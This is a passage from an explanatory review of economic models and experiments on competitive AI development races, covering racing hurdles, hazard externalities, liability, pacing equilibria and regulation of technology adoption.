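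More surprisingly, information can raise the danger. When µ is 2 and e is 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When all capabilities are public, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. At e = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If it were any safer, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. Close races are therefore more dangerous, and teams that can't see how close the race is have less reason to cut safety.

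Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. But the risk falls only when skill counts for much more than corner-cutting. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent when the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting (µ) is 5, but raises it from 56 to 72 percent when µ is 1.

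Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach this outcome in steps, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a similar game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

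The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. Analyses they hadn't planned suggested that players responded to each other instead. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title, because the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves.

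The setbacks hit only the players who took the risks, so the race had no externality. It suggests that competition can make people reckless even when they bear all the danger themselves, but it can't show how they would treat a danger they share with their rivals.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines a race with a shared danger and estimates how much each contributes. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5 percent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The model covers a "takeoff period" from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of all computing power going to capability research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent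 probability of a catastrophe, which destroys all three labs even if it starts at only one.

Delay can lower the danger by giving safety research more time, but it also means running dangerous AI systems for longer. In the model, each month of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 8 percent. At full speed, the hazard over the whole period totals 1.39. Delaying by a month would lower this total by 0.108 through extra knowledge and raise it by 0.026 through extra exposure. Gan calls the net reduction, about 0.0825, the value of a month. It shrinks as the labs slow down, because less danger is left to remove.

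A lab's hurdle is the least that one more month of delay must be worth for the lab to accept it. Gan's main example has the same proportions as the $1 trillion company with a $3 trillion prize. If humanity survives, each lab is worth $1 trillion and the winner gets another $3 trillion, so three equal labs can each expect $2 trillion.

Suppose one lab waits a month and the others don't. At a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, getting its money later costs the lab about $5 billion. Its chance of winning the prize also falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which costs it another $50 billion. The total loss is $55 billion, or 2.75 percent of what the lab expects to have.

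The lab comes out even if its delay lowers the total hazard by 2.75 percent. But it carries out only a third of the industry's dangerous research, so its delay removes only a third of what a delay by all three labs would remove. It therefore waits only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75, or 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3. In general,

racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ (kappa), the strength of the contest, is how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here $3 trillion out of $6 trillion. With κ at 0.075, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

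The hurdle has three parts: 0.25 percent a month from discounting, 0.5 percent from the hazard externality, and 7.5 percent from the contest for the prize. The externality arises because each lab ignores the two-thirds of the danger that falls on the other two labs.

A rule that slowed all three labs together would remove the last two parts. The delay would lower the whole industry's hazard, and one of the labs would still win the prize. The labs would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered the hazard by at least 0.25 percent.

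| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest but no hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality but no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs can finish with 0.06 percent of their computing power because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, the labs have almost 3,000 times as much as when they started, so 0.06 percent of it is more than everything they had at the beginning.

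### Dividing the blame

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. Removing only the contest lowers it by 63 points, to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of that reduction. This suggests that the contest accounts for nearly all of the reduction and the hazard externality for the small remainder.

The result is very different if the externality is removed first. If each lab counted all of the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the probability would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Then removing the contest as well would lower it by another 27 points, which is only 39 percent of the gap.

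Both calculations are correct. The two forces multiply each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger needs a reduction in hazard three times as large to make up for any loss, including a lower chance of winning. Removing either force first therefore eliminates most of the risk. Averaging the results from the two orders attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest, though this is only a convention for splitting a joint effect.

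The single-step results are more useful for policy than the split. A government that removed only the advantage of arriving first would get most of the benefit of a common rule. If it instead made each lab liable for all the damage it did to other labs, it would get less of the benefit, but still more than half.

### More labs, shared findings and one lab's restraint

Adding a lab raises the hurdle because each lab's research then makes up a smaller share of the total danger, and because each lab has one more rival whose prize it might take. If the prize and the strength of the contest stay the same, the hurdle is 5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into research and run a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, while four put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and run an 81 percent risk. In a related model that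 Gan cites, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed.

These numbers assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may do less research as their number grows. The total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five in every case Gan calculates.

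If the labs published every research finding immediately, both the contest and the externality would disappear. No lab could get ahead, so working faster would no longer improve its odds of winning. Each lab's research would bring the finish forward for everyone, and that lab would receive a third of the benefit and bear a third of the added danger. As in the share rule for a single developer, a lab with the same share of the gains as of the losses makes the choice the group would make, so the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to.

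Gan presents prompt publication of all research as an ideal. Labs that published late would still have a head start, and those that kept some research private would have a reason to race on it. Foreign rivals could also read the findings. The model counts only the danger that AI escapes control, so it leaves out the harm criminals and terrorists could do with published findings, which could easily outweigh the benefit of publishing.

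Restraint by one lab reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Most of the drop comes from the lab's own slowdown, which would lower the probability to 61 percent even if the rivals changed nothing.

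The cautious lab would finish about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from a third to around 1 percent. It would give up nearly $1 trillion in expected prize money, and most of the danger would remain.

A joint promise to slow down wouldn't hold either. At the common rule's pace, another month of delay removes only 0.25 percent of the hazard, far below the 8.3 percent each lab would require if it were free to choose. Each lab would therefore want to speed up if it could do so without bringing the others back into the race. Fudenberg and Koh, whom Gan cites, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, so the secrecy that reduces danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model could undermine an agreement.

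### Safety requirements and the White House accord

A government might require more safety research without limiting the speed of development. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. Gan's formulas imply that the probability would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had kept devoting half their computing power to capability research. But a safer frontier makes delay less valuable, so the labs raise that share to 75 percent, which cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

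At that point the labs have no computing power left for customers. They accept this because Gan's model leaves out revenue from customers and counts only what the labs are worth at the end. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less. If the labs kept the same safety share but followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, combines the two kinds of limit. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, those shares would reduce the risk to around 12 percent. AI Futures Project expects some of the safety research to advance capabilities too, which would raise the risk.

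On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

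Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Each lab would gain as much from hurrying as before, and its hurdle would stay at 8.3 percent a month, even if the four layers became compulsory.

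The audits could still make AI safer. Suppose they made each month of safety research 25 percent more productive. If the labs kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would respond by raising their research from 50 to 61 percent of computing power, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent.

Gan may be underestimating the accord, because the companies also agreed to fix the problems their auditors find. If a company had to fix a serious problem before it trained its next AI model, the audit would slow it down, and Gan's economic model doesn't include this effect. But the accord has no penalties, and a company that was behind in the race would have a strong reason to decide that the problem could wait.

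### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent probability come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The group describes itself as highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and gives the numbers "for the sake of example". It also guesses that strict, government-enforced risk limits would lower the probability from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the same reduction, and uses this to work out how much a month of safety research is worth. Every result in the model therefore depends on a guess about a different policy.

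Gan didn't measure κ, the strength of the contest, either. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research and chose κ to produce that share. Discounting and the hazard externality can justify a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5 percentage points, whether or not real labs care that much about arriving first. If labs hurry because they want revenue sooner, fear Chinese competitors or think the danger is small, the model treats those motives as part of the contest.

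Labs could be racing simply because they believe the danger is small. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 10 percent, a month of delay removes only 0.63 percent of hazard at the assumed racing pace. That is below the 0.75 percent hurdle, so the labs would go faster than 50 percent research even with no prize to compete for. Gan finds that this holds when the probability is below about 11.8 percent. The median AI researcher in the survey that Jones cites put existential risk at 5 or 10 percent, though that isn't quite the same quantity, since Gan's number assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. Still, a lab whose leaders shared the median researcher's view might race even without a rival.

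Gan also repeats the analysis with a 25 percent risk at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest accounts for 69 percent of that 21-point reduction if Gan removes it before the externality and 20 percent if Gan removes it after, an average of 44 percent. The conclusion that the contest matters more than the externality therefore holds only if AI is very dangerous.

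The strength of the contest also makes a large difference. If κ were half as large, racing labs would use 8 percent of their computing power for research, take 29 months and run a 49 percent risk. Zhang and colleagues found a quick loss of revenue on OpenRouter, which suggests that leads in today's market don't last long. That would point to a weaker contest. But the first lab to build AI that outperforms every human expert might keep its lead much longer than today's chatbot makers do.

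The common rule in the model also distributes its 69 months of development oddly. Each lab has to choose one research share and keep it throughout, and because computing power keeps growing, most of the delay comes early. By Gan's formulas, the labs take about 64 months to complete the first half of the climb in capability. They take less than 5 months to complete the second half, which carries three quarters of the danger at full speed, compared with 3 months for racing labs.

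The common rule therefore lengthens the dangerous period only slightly. It lowers the risk mainly because the labs have done five years of safety research by the time they reach that period. Gan assumes that labs learn as much about later dangers from a month of research on early models as from a month on the later models. If they learn less, the 6 percent risk estimate is too low. The AI Futures Project likewise criticizes constant limits on computing power because extra time is more useful late in the process, when the danger is greater and better AI systems can help with the research. A rule that tightened as capability rose might achieve more with a much shorter delay. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the risk is still 47 percent, but that calculation also keeps the research share constant.

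Another limitation of Gan's model is that labs can't choose how much computing power to put into safety. They race only by doing more capability research, not by cutting safety as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model do. If Gan's labs could choose, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety, because they gain nothing from customers. We therefore can't use the model to predict whether competition would lead real companies to neglect safety, and if it did, the model would underestimate the risk from racing.

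The common rule is the one that would be best for the labs, so it leaves out the public's losses from a catastrophe and its gains from having advanced AI sooner. Jones's model gives a rough idea of what a planner would do. At γ = 2, delaying 10 percent growth by a year loses about 0.2 percent of the value of the future, or less than 0.02 percent a month. The planner's hurdle is then less than a tenth of the labs' 0.25 percent, so the planner would move even more slowly and accept less than a 6 percent risk. With log utility, the planner's hurdle is about 0.06 percent a month, still well below the labs'.

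A planner who expected AI to end most deaths from disease and aging would move faster. In Bostrom's model, 1 person in 40 dies during each year of waiting, or about 0.2 percent of people a month. That planner would choose nearly the same pace as the coordinated labs. At today's actual death rate, the figure would be closer to 0.06 percent a month. All of these planners would go far more slowly than labs that require an 8.3 percent reduction in hazard to wait another month.

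## Why firms may race at an expected loss, and when they hold back

A company may keep racing even if it would pay money to ensure that nobody wins. Suppose ten equal companies, each worth $1 trillion, compete for a $3 trillion prize, and there is a 40 percent chance that the winner's AI destroys everyone. Each company has a 10 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 60 percent chance of surviving to enjoy the prize, so the prize is worth $180 billion to it on average. The catastrophe costs it $400 billion on average, so each company expects to lose about $220 billion from the race.

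Quitting is worse, because the other nine companies carry on and the danger hardly changes. The company that quits still expects to lose $400 billion, and it gives up its chance at the prize. It can't avoid this loss by staying out, as it could with an ordinary bad investment.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down. Companies expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them, but above that number they race at an expected loss. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that companies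 "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions to build it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that also binds their rivals would reduce the pressure to cut safety.

### The number of companies and the size of their budgets

A simplified race, which isn't the authors' own model, gives a similar pattern. Suppose the probability that a company's AI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its budget that it spends on speed, and only the first AI to arrive matters. A company that spent everything on speed would finish at a rate of 3 percent a year with a small budget, or 30 percent a year with a budget ten times as large. The prize is still $3 trillion, the loss is $1 trillion per company, and the discount rate is 3 percent a year. If each company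 chooses the best split given what the others do, the risks are:

| Companies | Risk with small budgets | Risk with large budgets | Average result per company when AGI arrives (large budgets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 19% | +$2.2 trillion |
| 2 | 34% | 29% | +$0.8 trillion |
| 5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 |
| 10 | 39.7% | 40.2% | −$0.2 trillion |

Speed raises a company's chance of winning and also brings AGI sooner. With fewer than five companies, each expects to gain when AGI arrives, so it hurries partly out of impatience. Larger budgets bring AGI soon anyway, so companies have less reason to give up safety to save time. With more than five companies, each would prefer AGI to come later, which holds it back a little. Larger budgets shorten the delay any one company can achieve, so it has less reason to hold back.

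Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk when there are fewer companies than the critical number and raise it when there are more. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few companies. In the simplified race, it would barely reduce the risk in a crowded industry, since a tenfold difference in budgets changes the risk with ten companies by only half a percentage point.

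The number of companies matters much more. A single company with the whole budget runs a 19 percent risk, and splitting the same budget among ten companies raises it to 40 percent. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so they can afford both safety and new capabilities. The calculation leaves out the usual drawbacks of monopoly, such as high prices and concentrated power.

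A company can also gain by binding itself to spend less on speed. With two large-budget companies, each spends 29.3 percent on speed. If one could bind itself to 25 percent, the other's best reply would be 28.3 percent, and the overall risk would fall to 26.7 percent. The company that bound itself would gain about $8 billion and its rival about $81 billion. If the first company bound itself to 15 percent instead, it would lose $73 billion. In this race, a company can profit from a modest commitment, though most of the benefit goes to its rival, but it would need some other reason to make a larger one.

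A cautious public project can also help in some cases, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The Harris School of Public Policy says such a project could encourage private companies to be more careful. In the simplified race, however, adding a public lab that spends only 10 percent of a large budget on speed makes the two private companies speed up slightly, because they face another competitor. Overall risk still falls from 29 to 28 percent, because the public lab sometimes wins and its AI is much safer.

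More competitors don't make every race more dangerous. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, has companies choose how tightly to restrict their AI, and the least restricted AI determines the danger for everyone. A company that is more careful than its rivals loses ground without making anyone safer, so they all end up equally reckless. The company that most wants to win determines how reckless that is. If the prize is π times as large as the loss from a catastrophe, the incentive for that company to loosen its restrictions is proportional to

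(N − 1)π / (N(N + π))

where N is the number of companies. When the prize is smaller than the loss, this is highest for two companies and falls as more join. With a prize three times the loss, as in the running example, it is highest for three companies. It is the same for five as for two, and about a third lower for ten.

The two models reach different results because they make different assumptions about whose AI is dangerous. In both, a small increase in speed is less likely to decide the race when there are many rivals. But in the simplified race, a careless company endangers the world only if it wins, which also becomes less likely as rivals join. Polborn's model assumes that a company's carelessness endangers everyone whether or not it wins, so the expected harm from being reckless doesn't shrink in the same way. If several companies would deploy dangerous systems at about the same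 time, Polborn's version seems closer to the truth, and merging companies would do less to reduce the risk.

### How the size of the catastrophe drops out

In the two-player model by Tan, players hurry no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. Let V be the value of the AI, I the cost of deploying it, and q the probability that it is safe. A catastrophe costs each player D, and the player who comes second gets a share S of the value. Going first is worth

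q(1 − S)V − (1 − q)D − I

and coming second is worth

qSV − (1 − q)D

A player deploys when going first is worth more. The expected loss, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the player deploys once V exceeds I / (q(1 − 2S)), regardless of D.

For example, suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the AI is safe with 90 percent probability, and the winner takes everything. A player deploys once the AI is worth $111 billion. If D, each player's loss from a catastrophe, is $1 trillion, deployment is profitable on average only above $222 billion, and a planner who counted both players' losses would wait for $333 billion. If D is $10 trillion, those two thresholds rise to about $1.2 trillion and $2.3 trillion, but the players still deploy at $111 billion. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which players deploy at an expected loss, which widens as D increases.

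Tan therefore expects a limited disaster, or "warning shot", to have little effect unless it leads to new rules. Even if the disaster convinced both players that the AI had only a 50 percent chance of being safe, they would still deploy at $200 billion.

A larger potential catastrophe can even make players deploy sooner. Suppose a player thinks its own AI is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 85 percent. With D at $1 trillion, it deploys at expected earnings of $56 billion instead of $111 billion. With D at $10 trillion, it would deploy an AI that earned nothing, to stop the rival from deploying first. At least one player must be mistaken if each thinks its own AI is the safer one.

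The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous AI. If both would instead wait until the AI was 99 percent safe, waiting would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 1 percent. That reduction is worth $90 billion to each player if D is $1 trillion and $900 billion if D is $10 trillion, so the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, and contrasts it with a 2025 model from RAND, a US research institute, in which players choose beforehand whether to race. In that model, restraint can be stable if the loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

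Tan proposes making whoever deploys first liable for an additional sum. Because the player's own loss has canceled out, this sum must equal the whole loss that the planner counts, which is 2D, or $2 trillion when D is $1 trillion. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which is the judgment-proof problem again.

The deposit may not need to be that large, though. In Tan's formula, a company pays the liability only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 10 percent chance in the example. But under the proposal, a company forfeits its deposit if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. A certain loss of $200 billion deters a risk-neutral company as much as a 10 percent chance of losing $2 trillion. This would work only if certifiers could recognize an unsafe AI. Both figures also count only the two players' losses,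 not the public's.

Sharing the prize would help too. If the second player got a third of the value, both would wait for the planner's $333 billion. If D were $10 trillion, the second player's share would have to be about 48 percent. At 50 percent, nobody would want to go first, because the leader would pay the whole cost of deployment and get no more than the follower.

Even without such a rule, companies may wait too long. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a company may delay to learn from its rivals' experience. In their model, competition can therefore lead to too little deployment or to premature deployment, which is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar.

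### When rivals can see each other slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two selfish companies that respond to each other, and find that they may slow down without being forced to. Each company chooses its development speed at every moment, from zero to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. When the most capable AI exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and only then, there is a hazard λ (lambda) of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

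The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means keeping level with safety knowledge. If the hazard is constant once they go beyond it, and the discount rate is r, the value of each course relative to current profits is:

pacing together = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing together = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Racing is worth more than pacing if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), because the extra growth outweighs the danger. Companies can't sustain pacing in that case.

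The other cutoff, (1 − g)α, comes from the case where a company is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The leader can remove the danger for a while by slowing to the pace of safety knowledge until the rival catches up. Slowing lowers the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard λ. If λ is above this cutoff, the leader slows down even though the rival won't, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium, while pacing is. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria, because each company does what it expects the other to do.

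The middle range can be wide. Suppose a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 30 percent a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 27 percent a year, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. The middle range then runs from a hazard of 1.5 percent a year to 15 percent. At a hazard of 5 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, racing is worth half as much to each company as pacing, yet both could still race. If safety knowledge advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.6 and 6 percent, because companies would give up less growth by pacing.

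Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies have internal models that the public hasn't seen, so a company could race in secret and build a lead before its rival responded. In the same example, with a hazard of 1.6 percent a year, companies can't sustain pacing if rivals see new capabilities more than about two and a half months late. The longest delay at which they can sustain it is about a year at a hazard of 2 percent and about six years at 5 percent. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing with any delay. But if there is any delay, racing also remains possible, however high the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay.

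In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also study two companies that can't restart once they stop. If the companies get very poor information about each other, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If the information is precise enough, both always stop eventually, though each would like the other to stop first.

These models differ mainly in how a company expects its rival to respond if the company slows down. In Tan's model, the rival deploys at once. In the model where companies trade off speed against safety, they choose the balance only once, so none can reward a competitor's restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the rival sees the slowdown and may slow down too. That model also has no outright winner, so a small lead raises profits somewhat, whereas in Tan's model it wins everything.

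Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a perfectly safe pace exists and that both companies know what it is. Nobody knows whether such a pace exists for real AI systems, or what it would be. If two companies disagreed about how fast safety knowledge was advancing, one that thought it was pacing could look to its rival as if it were racing, and set off the race both wanted to avoid. But the companies in the model care only about their own profits, and any concern for the rest of the world would make pacing easier to sustain.

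### Experiments with people and language models

In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players saw every move their rival made. Each round, a player who chose Safe earned 1 point if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. The winner of the race got another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race.

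In a race of average length (nine rounds), two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect 61 points each if the maximum chance of a setback was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent, and 7 if it was 90 percent. So racing was reasonable at the lowest risk but greatly reduced expected points at the other two. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time at the lowest risk and 56 percent at each of the other two.

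At the two higher risks, most pairs would have done better by agreeing to play Safe, and each player could see whether the other was doing so, but that wasn't enough to make them hold back. The temptation was large because a single Unsafe move could win the whole prize. Even at the 90 percent risk level, a player who made one Unsafe move in nine rounds against a rival who always played Safe would expect 99 points instead of 59.

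Fernández Domingos and Han attribute unsafe choices more to copying the rival and falling behind than to the size of the risk. People did choose Unsafe less often when the risk was 60 percent than when it was 10 percent, but the researchers added the 10 percent group later, and South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the other group.

The effect of being ahead or behind depended on the players' previous moves. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that they were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

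In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race in groups of two to five. They first used 41 questions to check whether the models understood the game. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate their expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic or changing how they had to answer affected their later moves, even though the rules stayed the same. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices responded differently to their rivals and to their position in the race. The number of players had no consistent effect, so the experiment doesn't help determine whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

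Neither experiment tests the main reason for racing at an expected loss, because a player who came second was safe from setbacks. A closer test would let one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings and check whether people took more risks because holding back no longer protected them.

The small stakes are another problem. Someone playing for £2 may gamble for fun or out of curiosity, and could act differently if a setback meant losing a company or their life. Executives also have months to decide and must answer to boards and investors. Copying a rival is probably the result most likely to carry over to companies, because they have commercial reasons to respond to each other whatever the size of the prize. But copying can sustain either racing or restraint, and in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range companies could settle into either.

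## Firms that adopt AI before its harms are known, and what markets correct

Most companies will never build a frontier AI system, but many will have to decide how soon to use one. A bank or a media company that adopts AI gets the benefits immediately, while the harm may appear years later and fall on other people.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should switch to a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. They find that the switch should be gradual, and that firms switch too soon when they bear only part of the damage.

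### The case for gradual adoption

In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a "disaster" reveals this at a random date, and from then on every sector still using the technology does damage. Some sectors can switch back, but others cannot. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

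Each year without signs of danger lowers the probability, p, that the technology is dangerous. During such years, p falls at a rate of λp(1 − p) a year, where λ is the rate at which the danger becomes known if it exists. Acemoglu and Lensman set λ at 5 percent a year, so a danger takes 20 years on average to become known. They start p at 20 percent, and it falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without signs of danger and 3 percent after 40.

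If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the planner switches a sector over when

R − 1 > pλη × [1/(ρ − g₀) + (d − 1)R/(ρ − g₁)]

R is the sector's output with the new technology divided by its output with the old one, so the left side is the yearly gain from switching. On the right, pλ is the chance per year of a disaster and η is the chance of being stuck after one. The bracket is the total loss from being stuck: the old technology's output, which the sector gives up forever, plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. The damage is d times the new technology's output. The discount rate is ρ, and g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

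Suppose the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the new one by 2.6 percent, the discount rate is 4 percent, and half of all sectors would be stuck. In a sector whose damage would be three times its output, the new technology would produce 20 percent more than the old one after 30 years. The chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck is 0.13 percent a year, but the loss would equal 221 years of the old technology's output. The planner therefore waits, because the expected loss is 29 percent of a year's output, more than the 20 percent gain.

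A firm in that sector may not wait. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm bears only the square root of the social damage, here 1.73 instead of 3. Its expected loss is 15 percent of a year's output, so it has already adopted. By their formula, sectors adopt after this many years without a disaster:

| Damage (multiple of the sector's output) | Planner, new technology grows 2.6% | Firms, 2.6% | Planner, 3.8% | Firms, 3.8% |
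|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 35 | 27 | 48 | 33 |
| 5 | 43 | 31 | 59 | 40 |

When the damage is no larger than output, the firm in this example bears all of it and makes the same choice as the planner. Firms adopt AI earliest, relative to the planner, in the most harmful sectors.

The paper's strangest result, also in the table, is that a faster-growing technology should reach the least harmful sectors sooner but the most harmful ones later. Faster growth makes the technology more useful, but in this model it also makes the damage grow faster. At 3.8 percent growth and a 4 percent discount rate, future damage hardly shrinks in present value, so the total present value of permanent damage is 500 times the first year's damage. At 2.6 percent growth, it is 71 times. The benefits grow as well, but most of their value lies far in the future, so delaying them by a few years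 loses little of it.

The result that faster growth calls for slower adoption depends on the damage lasting forever. If stuck sectors could escape after 20 years on average, the planner in the same formula would finish adopting in about 24 years at 2.6 percent growth and 15 years at 3.8 percent, so faster growth would call for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also find this pattern when damage is smaller than output. The original result therefore fits the worst dangers best, since human extinction is permanent, while harm to a school system probably ends at some point.

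The exact dates deserve little confidence. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent starting probability by doubling the median of about 10 percent from a survey of AI experts about existential risk, to allow for lesser harms. The model also doesn't work if the new technology grows faster than the discount rate, so it can't be applied to the 10 percent growth in Jones's examples. And it assumes that firms capture all the benefits of what they produce, which innovators don't, so it probably overstates how eager firms are to adopt.

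A more basic assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover the danger by using the technology, they learn less by waiting. A small amount of early adoption could then be worthwhile as an experiment, though Acemoglu and Lensman note that it might also increase the risk.

### Taxes by sector and temporary bans

A tax on using the new technology can correct firms' timing if it equals the expected damage they ignore. For the sector with damage of five times output, at 2.6 percent growth, the tax starts at 99 percent of the sector's output, when p is highest. It falls to 25 percent by year 31, when the firm would adopt without the tax, and to 14 percent by year 43, when the planner wants the firm to adopt.

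To set such taxes, a government would need to estimate the damage in each sector. A single tax for all sectors requires less information, but it can only delay adoption, not change which firms adopt first. Firms that bear little of the damage always adopt earliest. If they also do the most damage, the order is the reverse of what the planner wants. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

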